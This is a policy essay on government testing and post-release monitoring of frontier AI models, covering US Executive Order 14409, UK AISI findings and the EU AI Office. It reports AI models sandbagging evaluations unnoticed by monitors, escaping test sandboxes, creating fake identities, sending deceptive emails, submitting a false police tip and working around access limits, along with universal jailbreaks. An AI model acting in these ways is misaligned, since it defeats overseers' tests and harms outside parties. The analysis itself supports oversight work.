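Time limits can easily have this effect. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra could also use up to 64 helper agents, which a public tester with a small computing budget might not be able to afford.

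Testers may not know how good their test is either. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed the model to do this, so the finding doesn't show that Astra would do it on its own, but it is a reason to be less confident when a test fails to find danger. If Heron's testers thought it equally likely that their test caught 80% or 40% of dangerous models, they should treat the rate as 60% and the remaining chance of danger as 10%.

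The starting estimate matters just as much. If the estimated chance that Heron's successor is over the threshold is 50% before testing, a negative result on the original, good test lowers it to 18%. The same negative result should therefore reassure developers less with each more capable model.

A government test adds more information when its errors are independent of the company's. Suppose the company and a public institute each run a test as good as the original one, and both results are negative. If their errors are independent, only eight of the 200 dangerous models pass both tests, along with 648 of the 800 others, and the chance of danger falls to about 1%. If the institute has repeated the company's test with the company's tools, it will mostly make the same errors, and the chance will stay close to 5%. If the company's test is negative and the institute's independent test is positive,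 the chance is about 31%, higher than before any testing. A developer that had planned to release Heron based on its own negative result should then stop and find out why the tests disagree.

### What public testers' findings changed

Voluntary testing before release was still new in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By 2026, outsiders could compare some findings with what companies did afterward. In the best-documented cases, government findings led companies to change their safeguards, but there is little evidence that such findings stopped a release.

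UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is a fairly typical case. In six hours, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the updates were enough.

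OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, more cautiously. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in it, and OpenAI launched it with safeguards that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would inconvenience some innocent users, who could retry their requests on a less capable model. It said it was being cautious because it needed to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defences. UK AISI's attacks were adaptive, so they may well have contributed to this caution, but OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

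The American government had a more visible effect on the same release. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's announcement and its chief executive, who called the change "bad news". The broad launch followed about two weeks later. This is the clearest public case of a government changing the timing of a release, but it is poor evidence about testing, because the government hasn't published any result that prompted the request. The government had also used export controls against Anthropic's newest models two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had more than technical advice to consider.

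Evidence from outside Anthropic probably changed the company's stated estimate of risk. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI had made one of the disclosures that summer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute disclosed. The models' behaviour included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails to real people. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own, so the institute's evidence was probably only part of the reason. Anthropic still released the model, which is consistent if it considers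 a low risk acceptable, but it shows that a worse assessment doesn't automatically lead to a different decision.

Government findings can also arrive too late to inform customers. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI's results on the model's supply-chain attacks became public only later that month. Customers deciding whether to adopt Astra in its first weeks did not know about these results, although OpenAI may have known about them privately.

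### What Section 3 of the order provides for

Executive Order 14409 was meant to make this kind of testing more regular in the United States. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after rejecting a stronger draft in May. According to The Next Web, that draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text of the order in the Federal Register, covers model releases. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The three agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers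 "as appropriate", but the order gives no one a legal right to see them. NIST, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role.

The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, that means deciding where the threshold lies. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to include deciding whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. That reading makes practical sense because the order names nobody else to decide about individual models, but the wording is imprecise for such an important power.

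The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
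- It can work with the government to select the trusted partners who will get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the second provision, the government can get access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to partners, although people often describe it as 30 days before public release. If Heron's developer plans to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 June, the government's access could begin on 2 May, and the public might not get Heron until July. The agencies could therefore finish their work well before most people can use the model, but they may also have to finish it before the partners have discovered anything. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered five would still comply with the order, even though that might reduce a good test to one from the bottom half of the table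 above.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The section also attaches no consequence to a bad result. If the agencies concluded that Heron could cripple a hospital network, they could tell the developer and discuss a smaller group of partners, but they could not compel it to act under the section. On paper, the framework is therefore support in the sense used here. Critics who consider it a licensing system in practice are mostly referring to the administration's behaviour outside the framework.

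### Seven pages that nobody else can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline but wouldn't describe the result, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework in Washington with a larger group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

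Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks". Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency responsible for it. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The developer's own employees would have limited access during the review, which would reduce the risk from internal use but might slow final fixes to the model.

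Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the test more realistic because reviewers see roughly what customers will get. UK AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows why the final version should be tested. But the last 30 days before release are too late for most changes to training, so Heron would ideally get an earlier test as well. This is at least possible, because the order allows developers to approach the government about models still under development.

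Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In the group's explanation of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) supported rigorous testing of frontier models but objected that nobody outside the process knew how the government would decide. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

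Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's refusal letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a May draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

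These messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The first message came a day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, but the index doesn't identify the model, so the timing may be a coincidence. The index does show that by the autumn the selection process was in operation and affecting who could use new models. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the framework remained secret.

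### How much of it needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Published questions would soon end up in training data, and foreign governments could learn from them which abilities American agencies fear most and which ones the agencies can't yet measure. Attackers who wanted an unreleased model could use a list of trusted partners to decide whose accounts to steal. OpenAI keeps parts of its safeguards report private for similar reasons.

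The government made some of these arguments in its letter. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and it relied on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. It also said that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A developer that expected the government to publish its customer list might reasonably refuse to share it, and in a voluntary system the government could not compel it to.

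These arguments are much weaker for the rules of the process. A small company could learn, without seeing any test questions, how to request a determination, who will handle its model, how long the review takes and whether it can dispute the result. Axios pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August a White House official defended keeping the framework private by arguing that the government needn't "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. By October the government was citing national security and saying it couldn't separate out any part for release. Some of the seven pages may contain real secrets, such as hints about the threshold, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

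Secrecy also favours the companies that have already seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large developer can plan its release date around a 30-day review and prepare the security arrangements in advance. If Heron's developer were a smaller firm that hadn't seen the framework, it might learn of a requirement only after promising customers a launch date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, made a similar complaint on the public's behalf: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

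Nolan's sources indicated that the framework excludes open-weight models, which spares their developers a review and may help them catch up. But some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also means that the process misses Chinese open-weight models, which are among those that concern Washington most, although a voluntary American review was unlikely to persuade Chinese companies to submit models before release anyway.

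Liu proposes two remedies for the lack of outside checks on the NSA. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do, and the Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they would be a useful check on technical mistakes. They would be a less convincing check on political pressure, because several work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, would go further and move the work to a civilian agency that the public can question.

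Publishing the criteria for choosing partners seems the easier of Liu's reforms, and the argument for it is strong. Early access lets a bank or a utility fix its systems before attackers get the same tools. If the government draws its partners from lists of existing customers, it will tend to choose organisations that can already afford frontier models, though a rural hospital may need early access more. Public criteria would let such a hospital apply, or at least complain, without revealing who had been accepted.

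The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract spies and criminals. A developer considering the framework has to weigh that danger against the value of the test.

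The order's criteria are narrow because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. This is understandable, since the order followed alarm over Mythos's hacking abilities and the NSA knows more about hacking than about pathogens. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen and was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI's separate agreements with developers do include biology and chemistry, so the government could still test such a model, though without the order's 30-day arrangement. The distinction already matters for current models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before its release, recorded its highest scores so far on two of its biology tests. A version of Astra without the usual refusals also set a new high on a test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous genetic sequences.

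## Helping developers monitor models after release

A few hundred tests before release will almost certainly miss a mistake that Heron makes once in every 100,000 tasks. If customers give Heron a million tasks a day, the mistake will happen about ten times a day.

The risk itself also changes after release. One customer connects Heron to its payroll system, a combination the evaluators never tested. A clinic uses it to sort patients' messages, although the developer intended it for programmers. An update makes Heron more persistent at long tasks, but also more likely to work around a restriction instead of stopping. Attackers keep looking for jailbreaks, and one who finds a good jailbreak can share it with thousands of others. Over time, the pre-launch evaluation becomes a less accurate description of Heron and how people use it.

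### Who sees what

The developer has Heron's usage logs and account data, so it can see that one account has asked for 4,000 network scans, but it usually can't see whether anyone broke into a network afterwards. A customer whose database disappears knows about that failure but can't tell whether other customers have had the same problem. Police, hospitals and intelligence agencies see harm and sometimes learn who caused it, but they often don't know that an AI model was involved.

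In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) sort this evidence into three kinds: how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm or near misses follow. The first kind usually comes from the model's host, the company that runs it on its servers. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and provides the product, so it sees much of this evidence. When Microsoft hosts a model from the French developer Mistral and a third company builds the product, each of the three sees less.

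| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Requests, answers, accounts, blocked attempts | Harm outside its service, and use of rival models |
| Separate host | Volume of use, and some content | Why the customer wanted the answer |
| Maker of a product built on the model | How people use that product | The model's internal workings, and other products |
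| Customer or victim | Failures in its own systems | Whether others have the same problem |
| Government | Threat intelligence, crime and health data, reports from several companies | Most ordinary use |

Stein and colleagues mainly argue for connecting these kinds of evidence. If a health agency notices a cluster of dosing errors, it may suspect the hospitals' staff. If it also learns that all the hospitals use a product built on Heron, and that Heron changed the week before, it has a much better idea of where to look. The developer could then check the update before more patients are harmed.

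Governments can also combine reports from competing developers. Suppose a gang divides an attack among three companies' models, using four accounts on each, and each company investigates only when it can link 10 suspicious accounts. None would investigate. A public body that received reports from all three would see 12 accounts, but only if the companies had agreed to report suspicions they considered too minor to investigate themselves.

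This position paper's evidence that such monitoring works comes from medicine and transport. Its claim that governments are best placed to lead is therefore plausible but largely untested for AI.

### What governments have built since

Stein and colleagues suggested extending the voluntary agreements for testing unreleased models to cover data from after release. They had in mind something like the arrangement at Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. CAISI's agreements cover assessments after release, but NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions no regular supply of usage data.

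CAISI has also worked on methods. In 2025 it held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and its literature review grew to 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, meaning whether the system still works as intended
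- operations, meaning whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors, such as the quality of its answers and how clear it is to users
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people

Heron's developer could use the list to find gaps in its own monitoring. A team of security engineers would probably cover attacks well but neglect human factors, such as whether nurses have stopped checking Heron's summaries. Human factors came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored.

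The report mostly lists problems, so developers won't learn from it how to solve them. Participants were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they noticed something odd. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" The literature offered little help, since it describes reporting as having no central body. The OECD, the Partnership on AI, MIT and others run public databases of AI incidents, but each database uses its own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

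The report is also narrower than the 2024 framework. It covers an AI system and whatever directly interacts with it, and leaves out wider measures such as adoption and economic trends. That made the work manageable, but the main point of the earlier proposal was to connect a model's behaviour to its effects on society. Merlin Stein, the earlier paper's lead author, reviewed a draft of the NIST report for UK AISI, which gives the field some continuity. CAISI has less, because four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out. Their departure may slow the practical guidance that participants repeatedly asked for.

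### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The US government has made more visible progress with ordinary software vulnerabilities, weaknesses in code that Heron might find and a criminal might exploit. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate scanning so that teams don't interfere with one another, find flaws and confirm that they are real, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute the patches.

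A clearinghouse would be useful if a security firm ran Heron on hospital software and found 2,000 possible flaws. Many might be false alarms, others might already be on someone else's list, and the firms that maintain the software couldn't fix all the rest at once. The clearinghouse could tell them which 20 to fix first.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the order's deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating, with open-source software providers taking part. According to CyberScoop, the administration said Gold Eagle was already receiving information on vulnerabilities and setting priorities for patching.

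So Gold Eagle is probably operating, but most of the evidence comes from the administration's own statements. Figures on how many flaws it has confirmed, and how long users then wait for a patch, would show whether it achieves anything. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions about it unanswered. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had oversold the programme but agreed that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

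It also depends on companies trusting the government with lists of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to any attacker. In December, financial regulators had to answer questions in Congress about cybersecurity after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). A software company might reasonably ask about that breach before sending the Treasury a list of its flaws, though the breach isn't evidence that anyone reached Gold Eagle. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, supports Gold Eagle but is missing from a newer White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

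The more basic limitation for Heron's developer is that Section 2(d) covers flaws in software and doesn't mention the behaviour of models. The developer can use Gold Eagle to report a weakness that Heron finds in a hospital's server, but it isn't the obvious place to report that Heron lied to the hospital's staff.

### From signal to follow-up

Monitoring starts with a signal, such as an unusual log, a complaint or news of an incident at another developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. It announced them just over a week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Fortune (2026).

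OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of three problems at a direct competitor, which is the best recent evidence that companies can learn from one another's incidents. But the Hugging Face break-in was so serious that OpenAI would have found it hard to keep it quiet. A company has much less reason to publish a near miss, in which a model tried to leave a sandbox and happened to fail, although other developers could learn nearly as much from it. A public body that took reports in confidence and passed on the lessons would be most useful for near misses. Pilots already have a system of this kind.

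The next step is triage, or deciding which signals deserve attention, which is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's first search overlooked some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, the outside testing group, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

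People could not have done the second stage by hand. At a minute per transcript, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million. Using Claude was sensible, but a model reading a transcript may overlook the same things that an earlier version overlooked when it acted. Government testers could help by hiding some realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Finding 18 of 20, for example, would show that the search was good but incomplete. The fourth incident is also a reasonable argument for outside review in general, since Anthropic noticed its mistake only because it was preparing to show its work to someone else.

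The developer then has to share what it has learned, and different groups need different details. A victim needs dates, addresses and a description of what the model did to search its own systems for evidence. Other developers need the pattern and its likely cause. Neither group needs a public explanation of a flaw that hasn't been fixed. A government body could keep the full report and send each group the part it can use, but it would need staff who understood the technical details well enough to do this.

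Developers can correct a fault quickly when it lies outside the model. By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This may prevent a repeat without making the model less likely to try.

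The last step, follow-up, is to check whether the correction worked, and repeat testing by public bodies matters most at this step. In UK AISI's cyber evaluation of Mythos 5, published on 4 August, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October alongside a separate investigation by the institute, so readers could compare the developer's explanation with the tester's, which is rare.

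If the institute repeated the 43 runs on a corrected model, this time without live internet access, and saw no unsanctioned action, the true rate could still be about 7% by the rule of three. That would be a real improvement on 21%, but the institute would need several hundred more runs, on varied tasks, to show that the problem had become rare.

Public testers could repeat a small set of tests whenever a developer updates a model or gives it a new tool, and run a larger set after a serious incident. They don't always need early access for this. A tester that misses a launch, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1, can buy access later like any other customer, but it would still need the developer's cooperation to jailbreak the model or test it without safeguards.

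### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude used the site's form to submit a tip indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

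The police learned about it from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission.

Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its webpage-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

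Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company said it was changing its training and also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting web access is cruder than changing the training but more certain to work, because a model without web access can't send anything to a real police force.

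Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and much less severe than that of the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. The Philadelphia case gives this some support, because the police confirmed that no tip had reached them, though this was due to a spam filter rather than an Anthropic safeguard. The police took the matter more seriously, pointing out that unsolved cases involve victims, grieving families and investigators. Outsiders are less able to judge the other cases because Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

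This case should have been easy to detect. Anthropic had set the task itself, so no customer's privacy or contract prevented it from examining the logs. The police had the tip but no reason to suspect an AI company, and for 81 days nobody connected the tip with the logs.

### Which channel could have shortened the delay

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police. A channel for reporting incidents could have shortened only the second. Even an excellent channel would have saved only two days if Anthropic had noticed the tip on 5 October, but it could have saved more than a month if Anthropic had noticed it in August.

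OpenAI's warning was the best chance of earlier detection. It came within days of the tip, and Anthropic acted on it, but the July review covered cybersecurity evaluations and would probably have missed what Haiku was doing, which was miscellaneous tasks on webpages. Someone collecting incidents from several companies might have asked a broader question, such as which of the companies' agents could act on live websites. That question could have led Anthropic to the tip in August.

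Labels on agents might have worked even faster. Stein and colleagues want governments to support identifiers that show when people are dealing with an AI agent and which developer is accountable for it. If Claude's submission had carried a label with a contact address, the website's operator could have written to Anthropic in July, though somebody would still have had to look through the spam. Criminals can remove such labels, but a company testing its own agent would have no reason to.

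For the second part of the delay, Anthropic could report to CAISI, with which it already has an agreement, but CAISI's tests focus on national security and its taskforce connects it to federal departments, not to a city's police. Gold Eagle would have suited only one of the four categories, the one in which Claude exploited a software flaw. The White House briefing reached the government, but it depended on Anthropic deciding whom to call and when.

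None of the existing American channels was an obvious place to send a false murder tip. Anthropic could have phoned the Philadelphia police without one, but a public incident desk would have been more useful for setting expectations and dealing with the other agencies. The desk could ask developers to send a short report within three days of noticing an incident, even if they didn't yet know the cause. It could then forward the report to whoever was affected and warn other developers without naming the company. A month later, it could ask the company what had changed. If the scheme were voluntary, a company could still wait, but it would have to justify to itself missing a deadline that its competitors met.

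### Privacy, trade secrets and missing reports

Such a desk could work with summaries of incidents. Wider monitoring sometimes needs the logs themselves, which can include what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, companies can't legally share some logs without users' consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even without names, the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal whom it was working for. If Heron's developer reported that three users in one small town had asked about a rare disease, their neighbours might be able to guess who they were.

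Developers can reduce this problem by reporting totals for large groups, but the totals may hide a dangerous pattern involving a dozen people. Alternatively, a police agency could give the developer 50 email addresses that a gang had used, and the developer could search its records and act on any matches without handing over any conversations. The agency would have to trust the developer with the addresses. Users would also want firm limits, because they would have good reason to distrust a safety programme that gave the police an informal way around search warrants.

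Figures on which industries and regions use Heron would help officials notice that too many power companies depend on it, but they would also show competitors where to find customers. A government could promise to keep the figures confidential, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. They also suggest that limited publication might encourage useful competition. Publishing broad figures after a delay and keeping detailed ones private seems a fair compromise.

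Under-reporting is harder to fix, because the usual statistics make developers that catch less misuse look safer. For example, two developers might each have 2,000 customers misusing their models. One catches half of them and closes 1,000 accounts, while the other catches 5% and closes 100. In the published numbers, the more careful developer would appear to have ten times as much misuse.

Government testers could correct for this by opening 40 accounts at each company, with its permission, and imitating misuse. If the first company closed 20 of them and the second closed two, the testers could estimate that each had about 2,000 abusive accounts in total (1,000 / 0.5 and 100 / 0.05). The estimates would be rough, especially for the second company, and real criminals may evade detection better than the testers, but the estimates would still be much more informative than the raw counts.

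Voluntary reporting also gives a government a biased sample, since companies on good terms with it tend to report the most. If a company reports nothing for a month, nothing may have happened, nobody may have looked, or its lawyers may have advised against reporting. Compulsory reporting could reduce this bias, though it would be enforcement rather than support.

### Models that anyone can download

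If Heron's developer published the weights, it could no longer monitor most use, because it would have no logs from copies running elsewhere. It also couldn't cut off the people using those copies, since they wouldn't need accounts with the developer.

Many users of open-weight models rent servers from cloud providers or use a version that someone else hosts, and Stein and colleagues note that the host still receives usage data in these cases. A government could ask the largest hosts for usage totals by industry, or warn them about particular groups. But anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and careful criminals have the strongest reason to do so. Hosts' data would therefore give a fairly good picture of ordinary use but a poor one of serious misuse.

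Governments may therefore know more than the developer about how people misuse an open-weight model. If police find a copy of Heron on a gang's computer, along with the gang's extra training data, they could show the developer how somebody removed the model's refusals. Government testers could repeat that training on their own copy and measure what the altered model can do. The developer couldn't recall the weights, but it could warn hosts and change how it trains its next model. The testers could tell likely victims what to defend against.

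Monitoring closed models can also give some early warning about open ones, which UK AISI found to be four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. If a closed model's developer sees criminals using a new method of attack in January and tells the government promptly, banks and hospitals may have until the summer to prepare for criminals using it with an open model, which nobody can monitor. A delay of 81 days in telling the government would use up a good part of that time.

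## How support differs from regulatory enforcement

A government incident desk that asks Heron's developer for a report within three days is providing support. The desk is enforcing a law if the law sets that deadline and a regulator can fine the developer for missing it, even if the desk's staff and reporting form stay the same.

The table compares support, such as testing by UK AISI or CAISI under a memorandum, with enforcement, such as the EU AI Office's use of its powers under the AI Act.

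| | Support | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An agreement that the developer can refuse or leave | A law that applies whether or not the developer agrees |
| Power to obtain information | None beyond what the developer agrees to share | The authority can demand documents and access to the model |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer at first, but the authority can overrule it within legal limits |
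| If the developer ignores the advice | No legal penalty, though it may lose goodwill or future help | Possible fines, ordered changes or removal from the market |
| What may happen to disclosed information | Whatever the agreement allows, and outsiders may not know its terms | The authority can use it as evidence, subject to confidentiality rules |

The difference in the last row probably has the most effect on what developers say from day to day. Heron's evaluators know they stopped some break-in attempts after 30 messages. If they tell a tester without legal powers, they will probably get a longer test. If they tell a regulator, they may also be giving it evidence that their risk assessment was inadequate, so a careful lawyer would advise them to say less.

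One organisation can both support developers and enforce the law. The US Commerce Department includes CAISI, which tests models by agreement, but it also administers export controls, which carry criminal penalties. In June 2026, the department applied both testing and export controls to the same Anthropic model within a few weeks. Developers therefore need to know whether an official is providing support or enforcing the law, as well as where the official works.

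### The EU AI Office's two roles

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to an online guide to the AI Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these extra duties if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold.

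The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies sign it voluntarily. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. Heron's developer could refuse to sign, but it would still have to meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it had done so. It could also expect more requests for information, because the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will mostly check whether they follow the Code. The Code is therefore a less pure form of support than a free tool such as Inspect, which a company can ignore without consequence.

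The AI Office also gives advice in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and helping developers improve, and says the office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says supervision was "very cooperative" until August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* suggests that the office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

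The office has had its formal powers since 2 August 2026. It could use them on Heron in three steps:

- Under Article 91 of the Act, it could demand the developer's documentation and test results. Refusing to answer, or giving misleading information, is itself a ground for a fine.
- If the answers were inadequate, it could evaluate Heron itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It could demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.
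- Under Article 93, it could require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict Heron's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before demanding access or ordering measures. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, if Heron's developer offered to ban accounts after five failed attacks, the Commission could legally require it to keep doing so.

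The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 15 million euro limit applies to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. One with a turnover of 50 million euros could in principle be fined 15 million euros, which is 30% of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

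### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

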